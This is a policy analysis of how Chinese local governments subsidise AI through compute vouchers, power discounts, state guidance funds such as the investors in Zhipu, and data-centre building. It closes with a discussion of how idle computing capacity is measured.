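Shanghai's package of July 2025 also included 300 million yuan of model vouchers and 100 million yuan of corpus vouchers, bringing the total to 1 billion yuan. The Chinese text of the measures reserves the 100% compute subsidy for small and early-stage firms, for at most a year. Firms in the city's "AI towns", areas where the city wants small AI companies to cluster, can get up to 1 million yuan of each kind of voucher.

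A firm that pays nothing for compute has little reason to use it carefully, so Shanghai requires subsidy applicants to show that they used the chips. They must submit logs recording when each job started and finished, to the second. In the city's sample form, a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 10,190 of those chip-days, about 88%. The form has no field for how many chips the firm would have rented without the subsidy.

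Although Hohhot is one of China's main computing hubs, its budget for compute vouchers is one twelfth of what Shanghai announced. The city sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers, 25 million for data and 20 million for model vouchers, according to Lian (2026). Most customers for its data centres are elsewhere, and it attracts operators mainly with cheap power and land.

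Jingdezhen, a city in inland Jiangxi, is an example of what firms in poorer places can expect. Provincial voucher rules posted on the city's website, in effect since August 2026, offer up to 20% of a firm's compute bill and 10% of its data bill, with limits of 1 million and 500,000 yuan respectively. Officials may cut the percentage if claims exceed the year's budget. A firm deciding whether to rent more chips therefore doesn't know how much the subsidy will be, which makes the vouchers less likely to accelerate AI development.

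Poorer places can also set high caps. The municipal government of Suihua, a farming city in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, has published a provincial policy that lets firms there claim 30% of their compute spending, up to 4 million yuan a year, once they spend more than 300,000 yuan. This cap is higher than Shenzhen's in 2024. A high cap costs a province little if few local firms have large compute bills.

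Beijing municipality has directed some of its support at much bigger users. Under the city's 2025 rules, projects to develop large models had to use at least 80 million yuan of compute to qualify. The rules covered spending from May 2024 onwards, so some of the money could go to firms that had rented the compute a year before they applied. The city therefore risked subsidising compute that firms would have rented anyway, although they may have expected a subsidy when they signed their contracts. The 2026 rules pay research institutes up to 50% of the cost, with a maximum of 30 million yuan, and set much lower limits for other applicants. They also limit combined central, city and district subsidies to 50% of the cost of any one contract.

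The Foreign Policy Research Institute judges that vouchers can help pay for training small, specialised models but are not designed for the largest general-purpose ones. Spending by large companies supports this. Tencent, one of China's biggest internet companies, invested 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to China Securities Journal (2026). Shanghai's 600 million yuan of compute vouchers is less than 2% of that. Ending the vouchers could hurt many small firms, with little direct effect on the companies that train frontier models.

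### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

Some local governments also subsidise data centres' electricity, and this support can reach the biggest companies. They have cut bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent faced higher power costs after the central government banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025.

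The discount may only cancel out the effect of the ban. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as a foreign one, halving the price of electricity brings the bill back to where it was. The discount still speeds up AI development somewhat compared with a ban alone, because companies can afford to run more chips. But development may be slower than if companies could freely buy Nvidia chips. In this case, local governments are paying to reduce the burden of a central government restriction.

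Other power subsidies do not depend on the chip. In 2024 Inner Mongolia's regional government promised stable, low-cost electricity to data centres in the cluster near Hohhot. It offered extra access to renewable power to computing centres that cost at least 10 billion yuan and had more than 10,000 P of capacity. The region has plenty of wind and sun, so some of this support may draw data centres to a place where they are cheaper to run. Such relocation could still benefit the country as a whole.

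### When a compute subsidy costs more than it yields

Even a subsidy that accelerates AI can cost more than the extra activity is worth. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of three companies. One owns a general-purpose AI model. The other two pay to fine-tune it (train it further on their own specialist data) and sell competing products based on the results.

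The owner first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for use of the finished model. Each firm then chooses an amount of data, *V*. More data improves the firm's product, but it costs the owner *c*F*V*² in compute and the firm *c*V*V*² in data preparation, where *c*F and *c*V measure how expensive each task is. The government pays a share *x* of the owner's compute costs. Finally, the firms set their prices and consumers buy.

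Consumers always gain from the subsidy, because the owner charges less for fine-tuning, so the firms use more data and their products improve. In some cases all three companies also earn higher profits. But Qian and colleagues count the subsidy as worthwhile only if consumers gain more than the government spends, which is *xc*F*V*² for each firm. They find that this can happen only when *c*F + 2*c*V is below a certain threshold and the subsidy rate is not too high.

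The equations are easiest to solve if the two products don't compete, in which case the threshold is exactly 1. The table gives three examples for that case, with *c*F set at 0.2 and the original model's quality at zero. The units are arbitrary.

| Cost of preparing data (*c*V) | Share of compute cost subsidised | Consumers' gain | Government's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | One third | 0.173 | 0.153 |
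| 0.3 | 60% | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| 0.5 | One third | 0.016 | 0.021 |

When data preparation is cheap, the break-even rate is about 55%, so a subsidy of one third is worthwhile but one of 60% is not. When data preparation is expensive, no rate is worthwhile. A subsidy of one third makes firms use 29% more data in the cheap case but only 11% more in the expensive one, so more of the money is close to a windfall, paying for computing that would have happened anyway.

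This somewhat supports offering data vouchers alongside compute vouchers, if the data vouchers make data cheaper to prepare, though they cost money too. Qian and colleagues also find that falling compute costs can make a wasteful subsidy worthwhile.

Qian and colleagues weigh public spending against the gain to consumers, wherever they live, and leave out company profits. Mayors would judge the same spending differently because they care about the taxes and jobs that a company brings to their city, and most of the company's customers may live elsewhere. The model also has no rival cities, so it cannot show companies moving between cities.

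It also assumes that the owner can always get more compute by paying enough, but Chinese cloud companies have not been able to. Tencent's investment grew by only 3% in 2025 and fell short of its plan, which the company blamed on a shortage of AI chips. In June 2026 the head of its cloud business told China Securities Journal that compute was still in short supply. When all the good chips are in use, a voucher mostly helps one customer outbid another, and suppliers take part of the money by charging higher rents. A voucher spent at an underused local computing centre is more likely to produce extra computing, if the centre's chips suit the customer's work.

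### Signs of relocation and windfall

In May 2026 *Liaowang*, a newsweekly from the state news agency Xinhua, published an investigation into compute subsidies, *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026). It found that vouchers had become a way for local governments to draw AI firms from other places. One southern city offered each firm up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in a northeastern provincial capital. *Liaowang* did not name the southern city, but the description matches Shenzhen.

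Some local governments introduced vouchers because their neighbours had. One city in the Yangtze River delta, the region around Shanghai, is strong in manufacturing and needs little compute. It copied nearby cities' vouchers but could not give some of them away. The unclaimed vouchers cost the city little and did not speed up AI.

Other money went to firms of doubtful value. An official told *Liaowang* that some companies opened local branches for the subsidies, and that a government keen to attract business found it hard to judge whether they had anything to offer. Another official said some AI companies had taken subsidies and then failed or disappeared, leaving the government few assets to sell.

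The full public cost can exceed the voucher budget. The head of one local state-owned company said it had to offer cheap compute to help the government attract firms, because private operators refused to offer it. The subsidies went only to its computing centre's customers. The company covered its running costs but not depreciation on its equipment, so it was in effect paying part of the subsidy itself.

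*Liaowang* also described two firms that expanded into or moved to Shanghai. A software company in Jiangsu province set up a joint venture there after the city offered compute subsidies and found it a partner with computing capacity. A Suzhou company that makes chip-design software moved its headquarters to Shanghai early in 2026. Its deputy general manager, Yao Feng, attributed the move to the city's strong industry and its help in arranging trials of the company's products, and said firms needed such opportunities more than compute support. Many of the companies *Liaowang* interviewed held similar views. If they are right, vouchers may cause less relocation than officials hope, and more of the money may go to firms for doing what they would have done anyway.

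These individual cases cannot show how much the vouchers accelerate AI use overall. Comparing a city's AI use before and after it introduces vouchers would not show this either, because use is rising so fast everywhere. China's models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026, so almost any voucher scheme that began in that period would look like a success.

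Shenzhen's change of cap offers a better test of whether subsidies increase firms' use of compute. In 2024 the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau capped the subsidy for small and medium-sized firms at 3 million yuan a year, and in 2025 the cap rose to 10 million. At a 50% subsidy, the change made no difference to firms with annual compute bills below 6 million yuan, but it halved the price of extra compute for those with bills between 6 million and 20 million. If firms in that range did not increase their use any faster than similar firms just below it, the extra money was probably a windfall. If they did, researchers would still need to check whether the firms had moved the work from another city.

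## Local state funds as investors in AI firms

Besides giving AI companies vouchers, many local governments buy shares in them through government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that usually invest alongside others. Unlike a voucher, shares give the government a stake in the company. The government can sell them at a profit if the company does well, but it loses its money if the company fails. Until it sells, it also stands to lose if Beijing slows AI development.

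### How a guidance fund works

The public money in a guidance fund comes from government budgets. In Fujian, it can come from the general budget, the budget that holds land-sale revenue, or the budget that collects state companies' profits (Fujian Department of Finance, 2025, *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法*). Under municipal rules, Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia, also puts money into its fund that it used to give companies as grants (Baotou municipal government, 2024).

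Other investors supply the rest. Officials call this money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks. By mid-2024, state-controlled and partly state-owned institutions accounted for more than 80% of the capital committed to China's private equity and venture capital industry, according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (Yang, 2025).

Most funds are limited partnerships, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money. A fund can buy shares in companies directly or invest in other funds, which then choose the companies. Officials' influence over these choices varies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a government agency typically acts as general partner and keeps a veto. Under Fujian's rules, however, government departments should generally stay out of investment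 decisions and should not pick projects.

A city that puts money into a fund usually wants companies, jobs and taxes in return. Funds often have a local investment ratio, which requires them to invest a certain amount in the area. For example, if a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion yuan and asks for 1.5 times its contribution, the fund must invest 300 million yuan in the city. If the city has too few good companies, the manager has to back weak ones or persuade companies from elsewhere to open a branch there. Some local governments also require the fund or its manager to register locally.

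The announced size of a fund is often much larger than the money it has. Yang cites a combined target of 12.19 trillion yuan for government guidance funds at the end of 2023, but a separate count found that more than 2,000 funds had only about 4.5 trillion yuan under management in mid-2024.

Funds also suit local financing vehicles, which can no longer borrow freely. The analyst Zhou Xiaoqing (2025) points out in *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营* that a vehicle that helps run a fund gets money from the government budget and may end up with shares that pay an income. Zhou also sees a conflict between using a fund to attract companies and using it to support innovation, since the most innovative company may not want to move.

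### Which AI firms get state money

Beraja and colleagues traced government investments made between 2000 and 2023 by combining two commercial databases of investment deals with Tianyancha, which holds the registration records of more than 80 million Chinese businesses. Because 73% of the money went through other funds, they followed it through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90% of it to companies that produce goods or services. Their data cover 1,863 national and local government funds, with $912 billion in capital, and 45,419 companies.

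The study counted a company as an AI firm if its registered business scope included a term such as "machine learning", "facial recognition", "big data" or "automation". This very broad definition covered 1.4 million companies, and government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them. Many of these companies probably used AI or sold related products without developing AI models, so the $184 billion overstates what the state invested in AI development.

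Government funds put 23% of their money into AI firms, only slightly more than the 21% that private funds did. The two differed more in where they operated. Private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread across the country, and poorer provinces had a larger share of government fund capital than of AI firms.

Government funds also chose firms with weaker records, measured by the number of software products they had made. The table compares funded firms with AI firms of the same age and province that received no investment.

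| Difference from unfunded AI firms | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | 1.1 more | 3.1 more |
| Software products by the end of 2023 | 7.4 more | 17.6 more |
| Growth in software products | 533 percentage points higher | 414 percentage points higher |

Firms with government money grew faster in percentage terms than privately funded firms, but from a lower base. After subtracting the lead each group already had, government-funded firms gained about 6 more products than unfunded firms, and privately funded firms gained about 14.5 more. Beraja and colleagues argue that this growth is hard to reconcile with the view that officials simply waste the money or give it to friends. That seems fair, but, as with vouchers, it is hard to tell whether the money sped up growth or went to firms that would have grown anyway. The number of products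 is also a poor measure of their quality.

Funds did better when they invested in their own regions. Firms backed by a government fund from their own region had made about as much software before the investment as those backed from elsewhere, but by the end of 2023 they had produced about two more products, against an average of 19.5. This suggests that local officials or fund managers know something useful about local firms. Private funds had a larger home advantage, of about five products.

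The government invested first in about 71% of the AI firms that received both government and private money. Beraja and colleagues found that 53% of firms that took government money before any private money later attracted private investors. The chance of attracting them was 21 percentage points higher if a government fund from the firm's own region had invested directly than if a fund from another region had invested through an intermediary. The difference was larger for firms with weak records, about which investors had less other information.

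Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice of a firm as a sign that the firm is promising or fits future policy. But investors may also value the firm's political connections, or government funds may just invest earlier.

If investors do read government investment as a signal, an order from Beijing for government funds to stop buying AI shares would also deter private investors. Young AI firms could then lose more funding than the state itself had contributed. The effect would be smaller for established companies with other ways of proving themselves.

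### Zhipu and its city shareholders

Zhipu (legally Knowledge Atlas), one of China's leading developers of large language models, was attractive to investors before most of its local government backers arrived. By October 2023 it had raised $342 million from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to Caproasia. *China’s Zhipu AI Gets USD2.8 Billion Valuation After Latest Fundraiser* (Zhang, 2024) reports that in September 2024 a state-backed company from Zhongguancun, Beijing municipality's main technology district, joined a round that valued Zhipu at about 20 billion yuan.

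Other cities followed within months. The figures for March and April 2025 come from Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*, and the Shanghai figure comes from TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*.

| Source of the money | Date | Amount (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou state companies and other investors | March 2025 | More than 1 billion |
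| Zhuhai Huafa Group | March 2025 | 500 million |
| Chengdu High-Tech Zone | March 2025 | 300 million |
| Beijing municipality's AI fund | April 2025 | 200 million |
| Shanghai state companies | July 2025 | 1 billion |

If the local investors paid everything they had announced, their total of about 3 billion yuan was more than a third of the 8.36 billion that Zhipu raised before its stock market listing. That would cover roughly a year of research and development at Zhipu's spending rate in the first half of 2025. Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million, so it could not have paid for this research from sales. The local investments probably accelerated its work, unless private investors would have provided the same money at the time.

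The cities wanted something in return for investing in Zhipu. Chengdu hoped to create Sichuan province's first major AI model. Shanghai's investment came with an agreement to build AI infrastructure in the city with local state companies. Yet Zhipu kept its headquarters in Beijing municipality, whose government later presented the company's listing as proof that "Beijing" was at the forefront of the global race in large models (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). Several cities could therefore claim some credit for Zhipu's success, which is harder to do with a factory.

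Zhipu then found much more money on the stock market. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Five months later it announced plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, about five times what local governments and their companies had invested in it during 2025. Its shares had at one point risen more than tenfold, according to Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.

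This rise gave the early investors large paper gains. In June 2026 a Chengdu venture capital company held 1.11% of Zhipu, a stake that Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited* valued at $1.5 billion. If this is the stake that the Chengdu High-Tech Zone bought for 300 million yuan (about $42 million), its value had grown about 35-fold. Compute vouchers could not produce such a return, and a local government with this much to lose would have a strong reason to oppose limits on Zhipu's work. But a 1% holding gives it little control over the company.

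### Funds in smaller cities

Smaller cities rarely have an AI developer like Zhipu to invest in, and their funds may go into buildings and equipment instead. Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, set up an industry guidance fund of 2 billion yuan. By June 2026 it had paid out 1.085 billion yuan, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to China Information News (2026), a newspaper run by the national statistics bureau. The city has attracted more than a hundred AI companies, including the robot maker UBTech, which the newspaper attributes to cheap, clean power. The fund may therefore have helped mostly by paying for the infrastructure.

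Lian reports that Hohhot has set up a fund with a planned size of 3 billion yuan to invest in computing, AI and data. That is more than 23 times the city's annual budget for computing and AI subsidies. The comparison overstates the difference a little, since the money may take years to raise and invest, and part of it may come from other investors. But a fund can let a city back far larger projects than its annual budget would allow.

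The city depends on rent from customers to get back the money it put into a computing centre, which cannot rise 35-fold in value as shares in a model developer can.

### Developers with other sources of money

China's biggest AI developers do not need local governments as shareholders. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can pay for AI out of their large shopping and advertising businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent invested more than ten times what local state investors put into Zhipu in 2025.

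Younger companies have had other backers too. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, raised much of its early money from Alibaba and venture capital firms. Local governments can help such companies without buying shares. Zhang (2025) lists DeepSeek among six Hangzhou companies that the city's state investors had "supported", but also calls the Zhipu deal their first move into large models, so their earlier support for DeepSeek was presumably not a stake in its model business.

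A ban on local government investment would thus have hurt Zhipu badly in early 2025 but much less a year later. It would do the most harm to young companies without a rich parent company or access to the stock market, some of which might otherwise have become frontier developers.

### The 2025 rules on government funds

In January 2025 the central government issued its first national guidance devoted to government investment funds, the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025). It was a response to local governments luring companies from one another and backing the same industries. Its best-known rule is that government funds "shall not be established for the purpose of attracting investment". But it only encourages governments to reduce or abolish local investment ratios, so a city may set up a fund with the stated purpose of upgrading industry and still require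 it to invest locally.

County and district governments must strictly control new funds and get approval from a higher level of government, while provinces and cities approve their own. Under the guidance, the same government should not, in principle, have two funds for the same industry, but two neighbouring cities can each have an AI fund. Provincial governments and the NDRC are responsible for preventing such duplication.

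The guidance forbids local governments from financing funds through illegal borrowing or from forcing state companies and banks to contribute. But it orders them to keep paying existing funds what they have promised and warns against disrupting those funds' normal investments.

Some of its other provisions could speed up AI development. The State Council wants funds to invest early, in small companies and for the long term, particularly in difficult technologies. It also tells governments not to judge a fund by its losses on a single project or in a single year. Managers who no longer fear punishment for every failure can take more risks on AI start-ups. The centre was trying to make local governments better at investing in advanced technology, and this could reduce waste while still leaving AI companies with more money.

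Later rules followed the same approach. In July 2025 the NDRC drafted guidelines to stop local governments from using funds to subsidise industries with overcapacity, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). That December, several ministries issued trial measures on fund planning, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, which require each fund to name the industries it will invest in and choose ones that national policy encourages. This requirement does little to keep cities out of AI, which the centre wants them to promote.

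Local governments have rewritten their own rules in response, though not always in the spirit of the guidance. In May 2025 the Xiamen municipal government (2025) cited the guidance as the basis for new measures, *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, which included a 5 billion yuan fund for AI and other new industries. Xiamen planned to choose three to five investment firms as partners and rank them partly by the projects they bring to the city. Firms that rank well can expect more public money, so the fund's managers have a clear reason to attract investment even though that is not its official purpose.

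The national guidance covers funds that governments finance through their budgets, but a city-owned company can also set up a fund with its own money. *重庆市国有投资基金管理暂行办法* (Chongqing municipal government, 2026) goes further than the guidance by putting both kinds under one set of rules. Covering company-financed funds matters for AI because some of Zhipu's local backers, such as Zhuhai Huafa, are state-owned companies.

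Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai all invested in Zhipu within six months of the guidance, which did not forbid such deals and clearly did not deter local governments from investing in AI. A fall in the number of new funds would be weak evidence that the guidance works, because the number had already been falling for years. Beraja and colleagues counted an average of 238 new local funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 new government funds a year after that, a decline they attribute to slower economic growth and earlier, stricter regulation. A better test would be whether funds set up since 2025 invest more of their money outside their home cities than older funds did.

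## Data-centre building and what counts as idle capacity

Local governments also pay for computing centres, and many of these have far more capacity than their customers use. If Beijing stopped a city from building a centre that nobody would use, this would save money without slowing AI. The number of such projects depends on the definition of "idle", which can mean empty racks, chips that nobody has rented, or rented chips that are not running anything. The most often quoted figures for the share of capacity in use in China range from about 30% to more than 70%.

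### Eastern Data, Western Computing

The building boom took off in 2022, when the central government launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme. Most customers for computing are in the crowded east, while the west has empty land, cool weather and plenty of wind and sun. Some western solar projects sell electricity for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Under the programme, western data centres would take energy-intensive work that can wait, and eastern ones would handle requests that need immediate answers.

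The programme is organised around eight hubs, some in the west, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, and others around the big eastern cities. The hubs received more than 80% of new computing capacity in 2025, according to National Data Administration figures reported by 赵 (2026) in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*. Because that share includes the eastern hubs, it does not show that most of the new capacity went west. In June 2026 the east still had 55.9% of the country's AI compute and the west 32.6%, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026).

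Provinces wanted hub status. Shaanxi, a north-western province with cheap electricity, was not chosen. It built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks anyway, hoping to become a hub later, The Strategist reports.

Guizhou, a hilly and fairly poor province in the south-west, has had data centres for longer than most provinces. Huawei, Tencent and Apple all have sites there. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) cites residents who told AFP that the centres had brought roads, trade and jobs, but the researchers it quotes were less positive. The province's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, while its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. It also has one of the heaviest debt burdens of any province, though roads and other infrastructure account for part of that.

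### How much China has built

An MIIT official told a press conference that China had 2,185 exaflops of AI compute at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier (周 and 唐, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops (P), so this is roughly the capacity of 2.2 million Nvidia H100s.

Such totals mean little without a precision standard, because a chip can do more calculations a second when it stores each number in fewer bits. MIIT's total is for 16-bit numbers, or FP16. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same machines would look twice as powerful on that standard. (Yicai's editorial of November 2026 gives the standard as "FP6", which must be a misprint.)

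In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's think tank, put China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops at FP16 in June 2025. The National Data Administration put it at 1,590 exaflops at the end of that year. If the two agencies count in the same way, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grew by 37% in the first half of 2026.

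The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur separately estimated capacity at 725.3 exaflops for 2024 and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025, as 谷 reported. The official figure for the end of 2025 was 53% above that forecast. Either building sped up unexpectedly or the two counts cover different machines, so a growth rate calculated from one year of each would be unreliable.

State spending rose even faster than capacity for a time. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for computing data centres and found that state investment rose tenfold in a year, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. Investment in 2025 had reached 12.4 billion yuan by late July, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west. The tenfold rise began from a small base, and Tencent alone invested more in the first quarter of 2026 than all the state investment Reuters found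 for 2024.

The number of centres depends on what counts as one. Reuters reported that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025. 赛格大道 reports that more than 500 intelligent computing centres were in use in June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) reports that only 52 facilities had 10,000 or more AI chips. So most intelligent computing centres are much smaller than the clusters that train leading models.

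### Shatian, Jiashan and Ulanqab

Some of the newest projects are in places little known outside the region. In July 2026 Dongguan, a city in Guangdong, announced a plan to spend 100 billion yuan on a data and computing park on a barren island in Shatian, one of its coastal towns. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026), a report for the South China Morning Post, gives 2030 as the completion date. The sum is four times the total Reuters found in procurement documents for the whole country in 2024. But it is only a plan, and outside investors may be expected to provide much of the money.

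Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang on the border with Shanghai, has got further. It has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre. This phase has a capacity of 15,000 P, and the finished centre should have twice that. Officials say developers will use it to train AI models and design drugs. If the 15,000 P figure is for FP16, the first phase adds about 0.7% to the national total. Jiashan's location is unusually good for a county, since Shanghai's AI companies are nearby.

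Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is the strongest case for building data centres in the west. It has cheap power and a supportive government, and it is fairly close to Beijing. 赛格大道 describes it as one of a few western cities that attract the big technology companies. By June 2026 its data centres, including planned ones, had a combined capacity of 12.5 gigawatts, measured by the electricity they can draw. The figure for the year before was about 1.2 gigawatts, but it covered only data centres already online. 赛格大道 calls this a more than tenfold expansion. Capacity may eventually grow that much, but the figures do not show that it has done so yet.

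### Who builds, and who bears the loss

Local governments and their financing vehicles make up about 35% of investors in computing centres, according to the economist 盛 in *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (2026). He does not say whether this is a share of projects, money or capacity.

State telecoms companies are the other big public builders. China Mobile runs centres in Hohhot and Harbin with more than 10,000 chips each. The Harbin centre has a single cluster of 6.93 exaflops, which CAICT calls the largest of any telecoms operator in the world. China Telecom and China Unicom have built large centres too. Among private companies, Alibaba has designed a system that can grow to 100,000 chips, and ByteDance's cloud business is building in Inner Mongolia and Anhui. Local governments often help such companies with land and power, but do not necessarily own the machines.

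Local governments can pay for their own data centres with special-purpose bonds, which a project is supposed to repay out of its income. A project needs some capital of its own before banks will lend it the rest, and certain types of project may use bond money as that capital. In December 2024 the State Council's general office added computing equipment to the list of eligible types and raised the maximum share of a province's project bonds that can be used this way from 25% to 30%.

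Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion yuan and the banks want the city to put in 200 million of that. If the city raises the 200 million through a special-purpose bond and the banks lend the other 800 million, borrowed money pays for the whole centre. A small city could therefore build a centre it could never have afforded from its budget, but there would be no equity to absorb the losses if customers did not come.

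When a data centre's income falls short, who bears the loss depends on who financed it. Special-purpose bonds are government debt, so the government has to find the money elsewhere, perhaps from land sales or other projects. A financing vehicle owes its own bank loans, though its owner may have to rescue it. Alibaba's shareholders bear its losses, which gives the company a good reason to check demand first. China Mobile can absorb the loss from an idle centre in its much larger business, but a similar loss could cause serious trouble for an indebted county.

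Sheng thinks many officials are wrong to see AI infrastructure as a replacement for property. Property development once employed tens of millions of people, and each new flat led to spending on furniture and appliances. A centre with 1,000 chips needs a few dozen staff and does not lead to similar spending in local shops. Local governments also received money from land sales at the start of a property project, whereas they must spend money upfront on a computing centre and may have to subsidise it afterwards.

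### How fast AI chips lose value

Chips age much faster than the buildings that house them. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year. 盛 says that owners write off the cost of AI infrastructure over three to five years. He says that some cloud companies have stretched this to six years for their chips, even though a chip stays competitive for only two or three.

In a hypothetical case, a city spends 1 billion yuan on a data-centre building that will last 40 years and another 1 billion on chips that will be useful for three. If the centre has no customers for a year, the building loses 25 million yuan of its value and the chips lose about 333 million. The owner of unused chips therefore cannot wait a few years for customers, as a developer with unsold flats can.

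The problem may not show up in the accounts. If the city writes the chips off over six years, it records a loss of only 167 million yuan in the first year. After three years, customers may no longer want the chips, but they will still be worth 500 million yuan on paper.

China is short of good chips, so older models may find customers for longer there than elsewhere. Yicai blamed local government companies in its editorial, while 盛 criticised cloud companies for six-year write-offs. In both accounts, an operator that counts on six years of rent is still taking a large risk.

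### Three measures of idle capacity

Three percentages dominate the Chinese debate.

| Measure | What it counts | Figure | Population | Original publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Racks with equipment installed | 71.4%, June 2026 | All computing facilities in China | MIIT |
| Chip-hours used | Hours of AI chip time used, out of those available | 36.8%, 2025 | AI chips, coverage unclear | CAICT |
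| Utilisation | Computing capacity doing work | About 30%, date unclear | Intelligent computing centres | Inspur's AI research institute |

The rack occupancy figure has the clearest source. Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications bureau, gave it at the press conference on 20 July 2026. It covers every kind of computing facility, including ordinary data centres, so it could be high even if occupancy at AI centres were low. It also counts a rack as occupied whether or not anyone is using the machines in it. 盛 cites a lower estimate of 58%, from a Chinese consultancy, for racks in data centres that rent out space.

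China had about 3.8 billion AI chip-hours available in 2025 and used about 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to 赛格大道, which credits the figure to CAICT. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.

Those 3.8 billion hours cannot cover all the AI chips in China. A chip available all year supplies 8,760 hours, so the total equals about 434,000 chips. Yet CAICT, citing IDC, put sales of AI accelerator chips in China at more than 2.7 million in 2024 alone. Some of those chips are small, and others were probably not installed for the whole of 2025, but these factors cannot fully explain so wide a gap. The 3.8 billion hours may include only capacity that operators offer for rent, which would leave out the chips that big technology companies keep for themselves.

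The 30% figure is the best known and the hardest to check. Both 盛 and 赛格大道 attribute it to the AI research institute of Inspur, which sells AI servers, but neither gives a date or the number of centres. Four people told Reuters in mid-2025 that utilisation was around 20% to 30%, which is consistent with the 30% figure, but people in the same industry may well be repeating one another's numbers.

An average like this also depends on whether large centres count for more than small ones. If nine centres of 100 P are 20% used and one of 10,000 P is 80% used, the average centre is 26% used, but 75% of the total capacity is in use. If Inspur averaged across centres without weighting them by size, the true share of China's AI compute standing idle could be far below 70%.

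A data centre can fill most of its racks and still use little of its capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that 71.4% of a centre's racks hold machines and that those machines work 42% of the time. The centre then uses 30% of its full potential capacity (71.4% × 42%). The 42% is not an estimate for Chinese machines, because the two published figures describe different groups of sites. The 30% figure includes empty racks as capacity. If only installed machines count, the centre uses 42% of its capacity.

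According to 盛, journalists from the financial news service Cailian found that fewer than half of the racks at a centre in eastern China held servers, and that the installed servers were less than 40% used, so less than a fifth of the centre's potential capacity was in use. A 1,000-chip centre in a western city had similar occupancy and lower use, and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

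Even a rented chip may do little work. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that most customers, apart from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), rarely use more than 20% of the chip capacity they rent for a single purpose. He compared it to hiring a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. Fang's company charges by the amount of computing used, so he has an interest in making ordinary rental look wasteful. But the distinction between renting and use is helpful, because a fully rented centre can pay its debts even if its chips are mostly idle, and a city would regard it as a success.

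Engineers also use "utilisation" in a narrower sense, to mean the share of its theoretical maximum performance that a cluster reaches while running. When a cluster trains a model, its chips spend part of every second waiting for data from one another, and CAICT's researchers found that 40% to 50% counts as good. A cluster that never stops working would therefore still look half idle. Utilisation figures from a Chinese city and an AI company are comparable only if they use the same measure.

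Some local centres are heavily used. CAICT reports that utilisation at Ningbo's AI supercomputing centre has been above 80% since it opened in 2023. A centre in Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei province, passed 80% within three months of starting to offer ready-made AI models, which are used in tourism, schools, hospitals and local government. CAICT chose these cases to show what works, so they are not typical. In the same study, it says that utilisation varies widely and that centres led by local governments or state companies have more to improve. But Lichuan's success suggests that a small inland centre can find customers if it sells a finished service instead of just access to chips.

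### Why shortage and surplus exist together

While local data centres look for customers, China's big AI companies complain that they cannot get enough compute. *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026), an article in the official magazine Banyuetan, blames a structural mismatch, in which many of the spare machines are the wrong kind or in the wrong place.

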